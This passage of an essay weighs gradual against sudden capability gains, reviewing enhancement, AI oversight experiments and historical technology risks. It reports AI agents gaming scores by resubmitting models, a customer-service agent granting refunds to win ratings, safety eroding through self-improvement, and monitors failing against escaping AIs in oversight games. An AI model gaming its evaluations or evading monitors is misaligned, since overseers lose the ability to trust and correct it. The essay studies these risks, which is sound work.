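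The danger of a large genetic jump depends on how the variants interact. So far, geneticists have found that the effects of most variants on intelligence add up, which counts against the idea that many changes will interfere with each other. If the risks add up too, ten small genetic changes are about as dangerous as one change ten times as large. But Shulman noted that effects can appear to add up because the variants are rare. If few people carry two copies of a variant, studies mostly measure the effect of one copy, and two copies may not have twice the effect. Studies of ordinary people also can't show what happens to someone who carries nearly every favourable variant at once.

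The same uncertainty applies to gene editing. Editors can in principle add variants that neither parent carries, and they don't need a large batch of embryos. But they have to know which variants cause a difference, whereas selection only requires variants that predict one. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* adds that each edit contributes little and may damage DNA elsewhere in the cell. At the time of that analysis, editors could make only a few different edits to an embryo.

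### An emulated mind can test itself

An emulated mind could avoid most of these limits by testing each change on a copy of itself for as long as necessary, which would make small steps easier than on any other route to enhancement.

High speed would even help detect slow-acting faults. Yudkowsky warned that some kinds of madness might take a long time to appear. If a fault takes five years of experience to appear, a copy running a hundred times faster than a human brain would reveal it in about 18 days. This test works best for faults that develop inside the mind. It is less useful for predicting how the copy would get on with ordinary people over five years, because they would experience only 18 days with it. A failed copy may also be a person, and Yudkowsky described replacing one with a backup as possible murder. One reader disagreed and compared an early restoration to losing the memory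 of a day.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested that emulation could also avoid the problem of unbalanced parts, because speeding up every part of the brain equally leaves their proportions unchanged. Adding neurons everywhere in proportion might work too. Another participant answered that the brain has no single clock. It learns partly by linking events that occur close together in time, so a faster brain in an unchanged world might learn differently. An emulation in a simulated world could avoid this problem if the simulation sped up as well.

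The features that make emulations easy to test also let their owners rush changes into use. An emulation's owner could edit it, approve the new version after a quick test and make a million copies the same afternoon. Competition would give owners a reason to do so.

In a 2008 exchange included in a book by Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues, Hanson and Shulman debated how sudden the transition to emulation would be. Hanson expected cheap emulations to make the whole economy grow far faster. But he also expected investors to pour money into rival projects once one had succeeded, so he found it hard to see how the leader could be much more than a year ahead. Shulman replied that the leader could copy its best researchers and run the copies at high speed. At a hundred times human speed, they could do a century of research in a one-year lead. Hanson expected the easy improvements to run out quickly,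 in which case much of that century would produce little.

How much time society has to adapt also depends on which technology arrives last. If sufficient computing power arrives last, the first emulations will be slow and expensive, and society may have years to get used to them. If scientists learn to model a brain when cheap computers are already plentiful (a hardware overhang), thousands of fast copies could follow the first emulation within weeks.

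### Would enhanced people be safer than AI?

In recent years, Yudkowsky has argued for halting the development of more powerful AI and enhancing people instead. Supporters of this approach point out that enhanced people would start with human values, while AI developers have to create acceptable aims in a system that may not share any human values. Biological enhancement is also slow. A child born from a selected embryo takes about twenty years to grow up, so families and governments have time to notice problems and respond.

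However, the wait for modified embryos to grow up also delays the test results. If clinics modify embryos every year, about twenty cohorts will have been born before the first reaches adulthood. If a fault appears at age twenty, all of them would already carry it. Slow enhancement would be safer only if clinics also waited for results before treating large numbers of embryos or making larger changes.

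A person's values may also change as they gain ability and power. One reason to expect this comes from Bostrom and Sandberg, who suggest that more compassionate people lost out in our evolutionary past because they spared enemies, made less credible threats and helped others more than they got back. If compassion evolved partly as a way to get along with people of similar strength, it may not restrain someone who no longer needs anyone's cooperation. Most people's values change during their lives without disaster, but most people never gain much power over others. In 2009 Yudkowsky thought that a failed AI would probably kill everyone, whereas a failed human upgrade might produce an insane ruler, which could be worse.

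Smarter people might also build dangerous AI sooner. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) reached no conclusion on whether iterated embryo selection would make safe AI more or less likely. A more intelligent population might be wiser about the risks. But MIRI thought that work on making AI powerful is easier to divide among many researchers than work on making it safe, so more talented people could speed up work on power more than work on safety.

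Unless AI development slows down first, children enhanced as embryos will reach adulthood too late to help make the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe. A child born in 2027 will turn twenty in 2047, and many AGI forecasts centre on the 2030s. Enhancing adults or emulating brains might produce results sooner once the technology works, but would give up much of the slowness that makes biological enhancement seem safe.

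## Experiments on AI systems that improve themselves or supervise stronger ones

Researchers can copy, retrain and test an AI system thousands of times, which nobody can do with a brain, so they can test parts of the case for slow growth experimentally. They have studied whether a small capability gap is easier to supervise than a large one, whether safe behaviour survives a series of changes, and whether AI systems can do useful safety research.

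### Supervising a stronger system

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) measured how the success of supervision depends on the capability gap between the supervisor and the AI it supervises. Language models played four games in which a supervisor faces an opponent instructed to defeat it. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one hidden enemy. In Debate, a judge reads an argument between two models and decides which side is right. In Backdoor Code, a reviewer looks for a deliberate flaw in a program. In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop a fictional AI from escaping.

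Each model got two Elo ratings per game, one as supervisor and one as opponent. Elo ratings come from chess, where a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning. Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with each model's general ability, as measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. They then estimated how often supervision would succeed against a system whose general ability was 400 points higher.

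| Game | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Supervision would usually fail in three of the games. It appears to work better in Debate, but a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. Supervision generally becomes less likely to succeed as the capability gap between the supervisor and the stronger system grows.

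These estimates already include any benefit from small steps. Engels and colleagues assumed that a trusted model could supervise a slightly stronger one, which would then become the trusted supervisor of the next, and they chose the number of steps that worked best. Splitting the gap makes each step easier, but every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

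In the simplest version of the model, general ability helps supervisors and opponents equally. The chance that all n steps succeed is then

P = [1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400))]ⁿ

Here D is the total gap in general ability, and A is the supervisor's advantage over an opponent of equal general ability, both in rating points. The table shows the formula's results for a gap of 800 points and three invented values of A.

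| Number of steps | No advantage | 400-point advantage | 800-point advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 25% | 83% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 33% | 88% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 27% | 87% |

A supervisor with no advantage has an even chance against a system of equal ability, so extra steps mostly add chances to fail, and a single jump is best. With a 400-point advantage, four steps do much better than one, but eight do worse than four. In the earlier step-size example, an intermediate size was also best when every change carried a fixed risk.

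The real games differ in the same way. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, general ability helped the supervisor more than the opponent, so the best number of steps rises with the gap. In Backdoor Code, where it helped the opponent more, two steps are best over a middle range of gaps and one step is best for larger gaps. The case for small steps therefore depends on giving supervisors an easier task than their opponents have, which developers may not always be able to do.

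The multi-step results are calculations, because the models played only single steps. They also assume that the steps are independent, but a fault that one supervisor misses could make the next supervisor unreliable. The opponents were only following instructions to defeat supervision, and models trained to do so might be harder to supervise.

Engels and colleagues also considered what happens when developers repeat the whole process at regular intervals. If each round carries a 10 percent chance of permanent failure, the chance of getting through seven rounds is about 48 percent. Doubling the time between rounds doubles how long control is likely to last, but it doesn't reduce the chance of failure in any single round.

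*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) reports an older experiment that trained strong models on the answers of weaker ones, either in one step or in several. On chess puzzles, the strong model's accuracy levelled off as the gap between teacher and student grew. When the weak model instead taught a slightly larger model, which then taught a larger one, accuracy kept rising. The researchers still thought that a simple chain like this would not be enough to align models much smarter than their supervisors. The experiment also measured skill at chess puzzles rather than safety.

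*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) comes closer, since it measures gains in alignment. A model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) improved more under a supervisor of the same size than under one with 1.5 billion. But the larger supervisor was probably also better in absolute terms, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gap between supervisor and model.

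### How behaviour changes when systems improve themselves

Most self-improving systems that researchers have studied retrain on their own output, keep notes on past tasks or write their own tools. Few of them clearly qualify as recursive self-improvement. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that an agent that gets better at its tasks does not necessarily get better at improving itself. The experiments mostly test whether a system still refuses harmful requests, which is a narrow measure of its aims.

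*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports both gradual and sudden declines in safety. In one experiment, models taught themselves by inventing programming problems and solving them, and their scores on a safety test fell steadily over 200 training steps. This kind of training can weaken safety even when the material contains nothing explicitly harmful. In another experiment, a coding agent kept notes on strategies from its earlier work. After three rounds it refused 54.4 percent of harmful requests, down from 99.4 percent, even though the underlying model had not changed.

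The sudden decline happened in a simulated customer service agent, which the researchers tested every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 50, but by round 60 it had become much less safe. According to the logs, between those two tests it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and begun to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings. Someone extrapolating from the tests up to round 50 would have expected no trouble. Frequent tests can catch such a change soon after it happens, but they can't rule out that the next small step will cause one.

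Repairs helped only partly. Extra safety training raised one self-taught model's share of safe responses from 59.5 to 62.75 percent. Telling the coding agent to treat its notes as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate to 66.9 percent, still far below its original rate.

A single round of ordinary training can do even more damage. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) compared models before and after training in step-by-step reasoning on harmless subjects such as mathematics and programming. The original models complied with fewer than 5 percent of harmful requests, and the retrained ones with 60 to 95 percent. One series of models had been retrained on only about a thousand examples. The retrained models still classified harmful requests with 95 to 99 percent accuracy, so an inability to recognise harm does not explain their compliance.

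Yong and Bach repaired this fault in one model by adding just 50 safety examples to its training. The model then refused more than 95 percent of harmful requests and kept its reasoning ability. A developer who tests after each update could therefore fix the fault without a long delay. But training on a thousand harmless examples, which looks like a small change, was enough to cause it, so developers can't judge the risk of an update from the amount of training alone.

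Several papers from 2026 follow systems over longer periods. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports on agents that learned only from harmless household and web tasks. Their compliance with harmful requests, tested every 20 steps, rose sharply at first and then levelled off. No model returned to its original level of safety, and safety declined further in runs of more than 800 steps.

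An agent can become more useful and more dangerous at once. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) covers 21 combinations of agents and methods for writing reusable skills. The skills made agents more useful on ordinary tasks in 15 combinations and more harmful on malicious tasks in 17. Every combination produced some unsafe skills, but only 15 combinations led to harm in a later session, because an agent has to find and reuse a skill before the skill can do damage. That delay gives a reviewer a chance to delete unsafe skills.

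Newer systems can be more or less safe than older ones. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compares successive commercial models. Harmful responses became more common in the GPT and Claude families and less common in the Pixtral and Qwen families, although the Claude models remained the safest. Companies built and tested these models, so the comparison is more informative about current AI development than about agents that change themselves without supervision.

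A poorly chosen test can also miss drift. In *Break Step* (2026), researchers repeatedly trained eight language models on their own text. Five drifted slowly, and three lost coherence within three generations. Some of the incoherent output scored well on a measure of variety because no two samples were alike. That experiment concerned text quality, but tests can also miss changes in safety. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes models that became more self-interested and more willing to help with harmful requests after training on bad advice. The change affected only some kinds of behaviour, so a single overall score would have missed it.

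*SAHOO* (2026) presents a method for monitoring self-improvement that measures drift against the original model rather than the previous version. The original model serves much the same purpose as the saved copy proposed earlier.

The best evidence that checks between steps can work comes from *DoppelVet* (2026), which tests a method for vetting updates over ten generations, with each accepted update becoming the starting point for the next. Without monitoring or the ability to roll back, agents adopted a harmful update in 47.41 percent of runs, and safety got worse at some point in 30.39 percent. With the new check, those figures fell to 0.86 and 0.43 percent, and no run ended in a worse state. The check still preserved about 90 percent of the opportunities for safe updates.

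Only 7.76 percent of the runs without monitoring ended with worse safety. In about three-quarters of the runs that got worse, the fault had disappeared by the tenth generation, so an inspector who tested only the final version would have missed it. That favours frequent tests if a temporary fault can do lasting harm. With the experiment's weaker checks, which examined each proposed update separately, 7 to 18 percent of runs showed some decline, so the quality of the check mattered a great deal even though the number of steps was the same.

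### Turning time into safety knowledge

Formal models of when to pause include a parameter for how much safety knowledge a month of delay produces. That amount may be much higher if AI systems can do safety research than it was when people did all the work.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), each team of five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct one fault in a small open model, such as deception or sycophancy (the habit of agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs). The agents read the literature, proposed training methods, tested them in runs of about 30 minutes on a single chip, and shared the results. They had up to 48 hours and were not allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

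The agents reduced all ten faults they worked on. Their top methods also improved scores on tests the agents had never seen, and selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the improvements were often far from complete. In two sets of runs on sycophancy, the agents closed 23 and 29 percent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers proposed methods for seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, because only they could test and revise their ideas. Their score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it may partly reflect luck. But the agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the researchers, so a laboratory could afford to try far more ideas with agents.

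Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. Most of the cheating agents resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods the researchers reported as successes came from cheating, but they warned that agents that pursue high scores more strongly might tamper with the tests.

Another experiment came closer to recursive self-improvement. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The corrected model scored 65 percent on an audit of the ten faults, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This is an encouraging example of a weaker system aligning a stronger one, but the early version had already received some training relevant to alignment, and nobody repeated the experiment with a larger capability gap.

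All of this depended on already having tests for the faults. Some safety problems have no test, and others may appear only when an agent works on its own for days. Experiments on such problems take much longer than 30 minutes, so Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability. In that case, a delay would help safety, but faster AI researchers could not shorten it much.

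Safety research also requires judgement about which problems to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two research proposals experts would prefer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' choice on 60 percent of 92 pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing and an estimated 77 percent for human researchers. Each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the test can't reliably rank the models, and even the best score was only narrowly above chance.

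The experts found the task hard too. Ten safety researchers rated proposals written by an AI model, and at first they agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time. Agreement rose to 68 percent after they discussed the proposals in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only judgements made with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues also limited the final 92 pairs to proposals with clearly different scores. The 77 percent therefore applies to relatively clear cases, and the experts may be wrong about which research will prove useful.

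Some of the models' weakness may be easy to fix. They gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs that shared one. Agents that are good at carrying out research may soon get better at choosing what to research, but in August 2026 they still needed human direction on problems without a clear score.

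Poor judgement matters most when someone has to decide whether the next system is safe. One reason given earlier for preferring a continuous takeoff was that each generation of AI could help to make the next one safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this plan could fail even if no AI tries to sabotage it.

Some researchers argue that much of the evidence about alignment is indirect. Researchers can't give a powerful system the chance to cause a disaster and see what happens, so they test it in safer settings and judge how far the results carry over. Human judgement on such questions has systematic flaws, so if developers train AI systems to do research that satisfies human reviewers, the remaining errors will tend to be ones reviewers miss.

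A lot of evidence may give false confidence, because studies by the same AI can share a mistake. Suppose ten tests each have a 20 percent chance of missing a dangerous system. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But if they all depend on one assumption, which has a 20 percent chance of being wrong in a way that makes them all miss the system, the chance is about 20 percent, and an eleventh test built on the same assumption would hardly reduce it.

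Bowkis and colleagues offer an argument rather than an experiment, and it doesn't conflict with the success of Chen's agents, which worked on faults with clear scores. Together, the two papers suggest that the value of extra time depends on how people use it. More time would let human reviewers read AI-written research carefully, but it would not help with errors that no reviewer can recognise unless researchers also found better ways to check the work.

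Scalable oversight protocols are procedures that help people supervise systems more capable than themselves. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading laboratory using them in its actual development work.

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) doubts that people could ever hand all alignment work over to AI. He points out that building a fully automated alignment researcher would be the last alignment work humans did, so they would have to get it right without its help. He considers such a system better than nothing if recursive self-improvement goes ahead anyway, but calls relying on it a "Hail Mary". He also notes that leading models have recently shown faults that researchers may not have foreseen, which is a reason to keep people involved and to move slowly enough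 for them to follow.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have compared the safety of AI systems that reached the same level of capability by small steps and by large ones. The chess experiment comes closest, along with *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024), which placed intermediate models between a weak supervisor and a stronger model and scored the results for deception. Both vary the chain of supervisors for a strong model that already exists, but not how that model acquired its abilities.

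A direct test would start with three identical copies of one model. The first would be trained in ten rounds, with a safety check and a chance to roll back after each. The second would get the same training all at once, with one check at the end. The third would be trained in ten rounds but checked only at the end, to show whether any benefit came from the small steps or from the extra checks. When all three reached the same score on tests of ability, auditors who didn't know which was which would look for unsafe behaviour. Researchers could already run this test on small open models like those in Chen's experiments, though the results might not carry over to systems more capable than the people auditing them.

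## The historical record of gradual and sudden change

Nobody can observe the same technology developing at two different speeds, so anyone who asks whether gradual change was safer has to compare different technologies. The usual argument for gradual change is that early, weak versions of a technology cause small accidents, and people investigate the accidents and fix the faults before later versions can do much more harm.

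### What airlines learned from crashes

Commercial aviation fits this argument well because the industry learned about metal fatigue while each crash still killed relatively few people. The first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, entered service in 1952. In 1954, two Comets broke apart over the Mediterranean within three months, killing 56 people. British engineers put a Comet's fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure until the metal tore. They concluded that repeated flights had weakened the metal. A redesigned Comet began carrying passengers in 1958, and other manufacturers also used the findings. The early Comets had about forty seats, while the Boeing 747, which entered service in 1970, had more than 350.

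Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has calculated the risk to airline passengers worldwide since 1968.

| Period | Passenger deaths |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 per 350,000 boardings |
| 1978–1987 | 1 per 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 per 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 per 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 per 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 per 13.7 million |

The risk of air travel fell by a factor of about 39 in half a century, partly through accident investigations and partly through better engines, radar and flight simulators. Investigators had unusually good conditions for learning. Crashes were common enough to reveal patterns and small enough for the industry to survive. They left wreckage and recordings, and regulators could order airlines to repair every aircraft of the same type.

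Reviewers can still miss problems with small changes. The Boeing 737 MAX got less scrutiny because it looked like a small change to an airliner that first flew in 1967. Boeing had added software that could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor, and had persuaded regulators that pilots of the older 737 needed little extra training. The aircraft crashed twice within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

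### Accepting danger one step at a time

The opposing argument is that people accept slow dangers without deciding to. Each step looks much like the last, and each uneventful step makes the people who worried about it seem alarmist. A project with a clear threshold, such as the first nuclear test, at least has a date by which somebody must decide whether it is safe.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan found this kind of gradual acceptance at NASA. Starting in 1981, engineers noticed after some flights that hot gas had damaged rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets. The shuttles returned safely, so managers came to treat the damage as normal. In January 1986 a seal failed and the shuttle Challenger broke apart, killing all seven people on board.

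The 24 successful missions before Challenger were weak evidence of safety. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 missions, or about 1.5 percent. At that rate, the chance of 24 successes in a row is

0.985²⁴ ≈ 0.70

A run of successes was therefore likely even though the shuttle was far more dangerous than an airliner.

Climate change is a larger example. Scientific advisers warned the US president about carbon dioxide in 1965, when the air contained about 320 parts per million. It now contains more than 420, and no single year's emissions crossed an obvious line. The response has been weak partly because the danger grew slowly, but also because cutting emissions means replacing the world's main sources of energy. The ozone layer was also thinning slowly, but governments acted much faster on the chemicals responsible, which industry could replace more cheaply. The cost of stopping a danger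 may matter as much as whether it is gradual.

### How well people examined the clear thresholds

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller warned colleagues at Berkeley that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. If that released enough energy to cause more fusion, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes what followed. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later led the laboratory that built the bomb, went to discuss the danger with Arthur Compton, another senior physicist. They concluded that they needed more experiments to confirm that this could not happen. Hans Bethe, the laboratory's head of theory, estimated that the risk was very low. But when the first test, Trinity, took place in July 1945, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

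The theoretical argument was strong. Hot air loses energy as X-rays, so the reaction can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than radiation carries it away. In a 1946 report, Teller and two colleagues calculated that the losses would always exceed the energy produced, even if nitrogen were more reactive than they expected. They also found that the safety margin shrank at higher temperatures, and they called for more work because they lacked experimental data. According to Wiescher and Langanke, accelerator measurements at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the 1950s showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than Teller and his colleagues had assumed.

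The physicists examined the danger before the test, and they were right, but they went ahead without waiting for the measurements. President Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam and wanted to know whether the United States had a working bomb. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), a history of the test, describes the pressure to keep to the planned date. Hours before the explosion, the physicist Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether it would destroy the world.

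It is also unclear how much risk the project's leaders would have accepted. According to a 1959 interview, Compton would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had exceeded three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, could not see how any meaningful calculation would have produced such a figure. Bethe told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk of three in a million amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations.

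Physicists can also make serious mistakes in this kind of calculation. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo released about 15 megatons instead of the predicted 6, because its designers had underestimated a reaction in the fuel. The larger explosion spread radioactive fallout over inhabited islands.

Particle colliders faced a similar review half a century later. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, some people feared that it might create strangelets, hypothetical particles that could convert ordinary matter into more of themselves and consume the Earth. Cosmic rays cause energetic collisions on the Moon, which has survived for 4.5 billion years, and physicists used this to set upper limits on the risk. They also had theoretical reasons to think that dangerous strangelets don't exist.

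Kent found serious errors in how the reviewers interpreted these limits. One group limited the risk to 2 in 100 million over the collider's planned ten years and inferred that it would be safe to run for 500 million years. But 500 million years is 50 million periods of ten years, and

50 million × 2/100 million = 1

The limit therefore couldn't rule out the experiments destroying the Earth during that time. Another group described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew the remark after Kent criticised it. By then, as Kent understood it, the US government had approved the experiments partly on the basis of the original paper. These numbers show that the review was a poor guide to how much risk the public should accept, but not that the collider was dangerous, because an upper limit isn't an estimate.

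A clear threshold did lead to a pause in genetics. In 1974 biologists voluntarily stopped some experiments that combined DNA from different species, before anyone was harmed. They met the next year at Asilomar in California and agreed to match the precautions to the risk of each experiment. They relaxed the rules as they gained experience.

These cases support the claim that a visible threshold attracts attention, but the quality of that attention varied. They also suggest that a society can combine gradual growth with clear decision points. Drug regulators do this by requiring small trials before large ones. A developer may still try to avoid a review by presenting a change as too minor to need one, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX.

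### How often technology jumps

If large jumps almost never happened, societies would have little reason to prepare for them. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) looked for jumps in the history of technology. The researchers collected around ninety suggestions, many from friends and from questions posted online (AI Impacts, 2019), and ended up with 38 trends in areas such as ship size, bridge length and explosive power.

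They measured each jump by how many years early the progress arrived. Suppose a technology improves by 2 units a year and stood at 600 units five years ago. If a new invention suddenly takes it to 800, the calculation is

Progress since the last measurement = 800 − 600 = 200 units

Time this would normally take = 200 / 2 = 100 years

Size of the jump = 100 − 5 = 95 years

AI Impacts found 88 jumps equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, including 39 equal to more than a hundred years. Many came from trends with sparse or erratic data, where almost any new point could look like a jump. Only ten events caused a jump of more than a hundred years that clearly broke with the earlier trend.

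| Event | What jumped | Size in years |
|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Height reached by a human-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |

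The measured size of a jump depends heavily on the trend it is compared with. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship size had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if growth had been accelerating towards a vertical asymptote. The second trend fits the data better.

Gradual progress can also cause a jump when it passes a hidden threshold. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives transatlantic flight as an example. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they couldn't affect the speed record for crossing the ocean until their range reached about 1,600 miles, when the record roughly quadrupled. Someone could have predicted this jump by following the range and speed of aeroplanes, but not by following ocean crossings alone.

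On average, each trend had about a 0.1 percent chance per year of a large, clear jump. At that rate, a society following a hundred trends would see one such jump about every ten years. The rate is probably lower for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps.

Most jumps also did little harm. The Great Eastern lost money for years, and the telegraph mainly made messages faster. Jumps were more common in single features, such as the size of a ship, than in measures of how well a technology did its job. But nuclear weapons and long-range missiles transformed war within twelve years of each other, so a low average rate is only somewhat reassuring. The study measured how often jumps happen but did not measure how well societies coped with them.

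Grace also noticed that jumps often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, 14 had a jump at the same time as at least one of those changes. She described this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a society that has just had a jump should expect further progress to be fast too, and may have less time to adapt than the old trend suggests.

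Neither of the two AI trends in the study showed a jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. One trend tracked chess programs from 1984 to 2018, and the other tracked image recognition, including the neural network AlexNet's competition win in 2012. Neither trend covers AI systems that do research on AI.

### Institutions that can't speed up

The first intercontinental missiles cut the time to deliver a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes, but leaders still thought and talked at the same speed. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI could create this problem across society by producing a century of technological progress in less than a decade.

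Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year, while they estimate that the combined effort of AI systems grows at least 25-fold a year. Once AI does as much research as people, it would account for most of the growth in total research effort. They calculate that making a century of progress in a decade would take roughly a 600-fold increase in research effort, which they raise to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and limited equipment. Even in their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year after it matches human effort, an increase of about ten million-fold over ten years.

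If events sped up tenfold, people and institutions would have less time to respond to each one because they couldn't speed up as much. Forethought compares this to a century in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At that pace, the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that the US government would have chosen a riskier course if it had had to decide within 24 hours.

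Faster change would also make it harder to learn from accidents. The Comet carried no passengers for more than four years after the second crash in 1954. If technology advanced ten times as fast while investigators and engineers worked at the same speed, about 45 years' worth of change would happen before the redesigned aircraft was ready, and the lessons might apply to a machine nobody used any more.

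AI advisers could help people decide faster, and Forethought expects them to be useful. But people would have to make some decisions before reliable advisers existed, and even with advisers, they would need time to understand the advice and agree on what to do. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that governments should prepare early for decisions they may later have to make quickly. They don't claim that faster progress would be worse overall.

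In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations will determine how fast AI changes society. If AI discovers a promising drug in an afternoon, for example, clinical trials may still take years. They want to find ways to make such trials faster without giving up safety, rather than assume that AI will do away with them or that they can't change.

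Slow adoption gives people time to find faults. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, discusses a sepsis-prediction tool that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed about two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Doctors could discover this because they were still treating patients themselves.

Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object to preserving existing institutions for their own sake. They also think making society more resilient deserves more attention, since highly capable models will probably be widely available whatever any one developer does.

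Institutional delays protect people best from dangers that arise through ordinary adoption, such as a faulty medical tool. They protect much less if a dangerous system causes harm inside a laboratory, or if criminals use it without approval. In those cases the technology can advance faster than institutions respond, which is the situation MacAskill and Moorhouse fear. Slower development would then give institutions more time to respond, which slow adoption can't do.

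### Failures that nobody survives or notices

A society can learn only from failures it survives, so the historical record cannot include human extinction. If the Trinity test had ignited the atmosphere, nobody would be alive to count it as a failure. Anyone who looks back will find that the world survived, so its survival is much weaker evidence of good judgement than a run of safe flights. The Moon's survival is better evidence in the collider case, because people could have existed to notice if it had been destroyed.

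People also have to notice a failure in time. Asbestos can cause mesothelioma, a cancer that usually appears decades after exposure. Britain imported the most asbestos in the 1960s and 1970s, but deaths from mesothelioma did not level off at about 2,500 a year until the 2010s. Industry adopted asbestos more slowly than most technologies, and the early users did get ill, but millions of people had been exposed by the time the full harm was clear.

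People can learn the same lessons from near misses as from disasters, with much less harm, if the right people hear about them. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, the Soviet officer Vasili Arkhipov helped persuade a submarine captain not to fire a nuclear torpedo at American ships. The Americans had been dropping small explosives to force the submarine to the surface, and learned only decades later that it had a nuclear weapon on board.

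## Measurements of AI progress, and whether slowing down stores up a jump

The faster a technology advances, the less time people have to learn from an accident or a near miss. By late 2026, most measures showed AI advancing faster than in 2023, but they differed on when it sped up and by how much.

### How fast AI is advancing

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. In *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic report that this length now doubles about every four months, whereas it used to double every seven. Claude Opus 3 managed software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024. Later Claude models managed tasks of an hour and a half in 2025 and 12 hours in 2026.

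An eightfold rise in task length doesn't make a system eight times as useful or as dangerous. METR is also running short of tasks that are hard enough. It found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were also warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

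The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, about when developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no speed-up in one of the four measures it examined, a test in which models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Progress may have sped up mainly on the kinds of task that developers train for.

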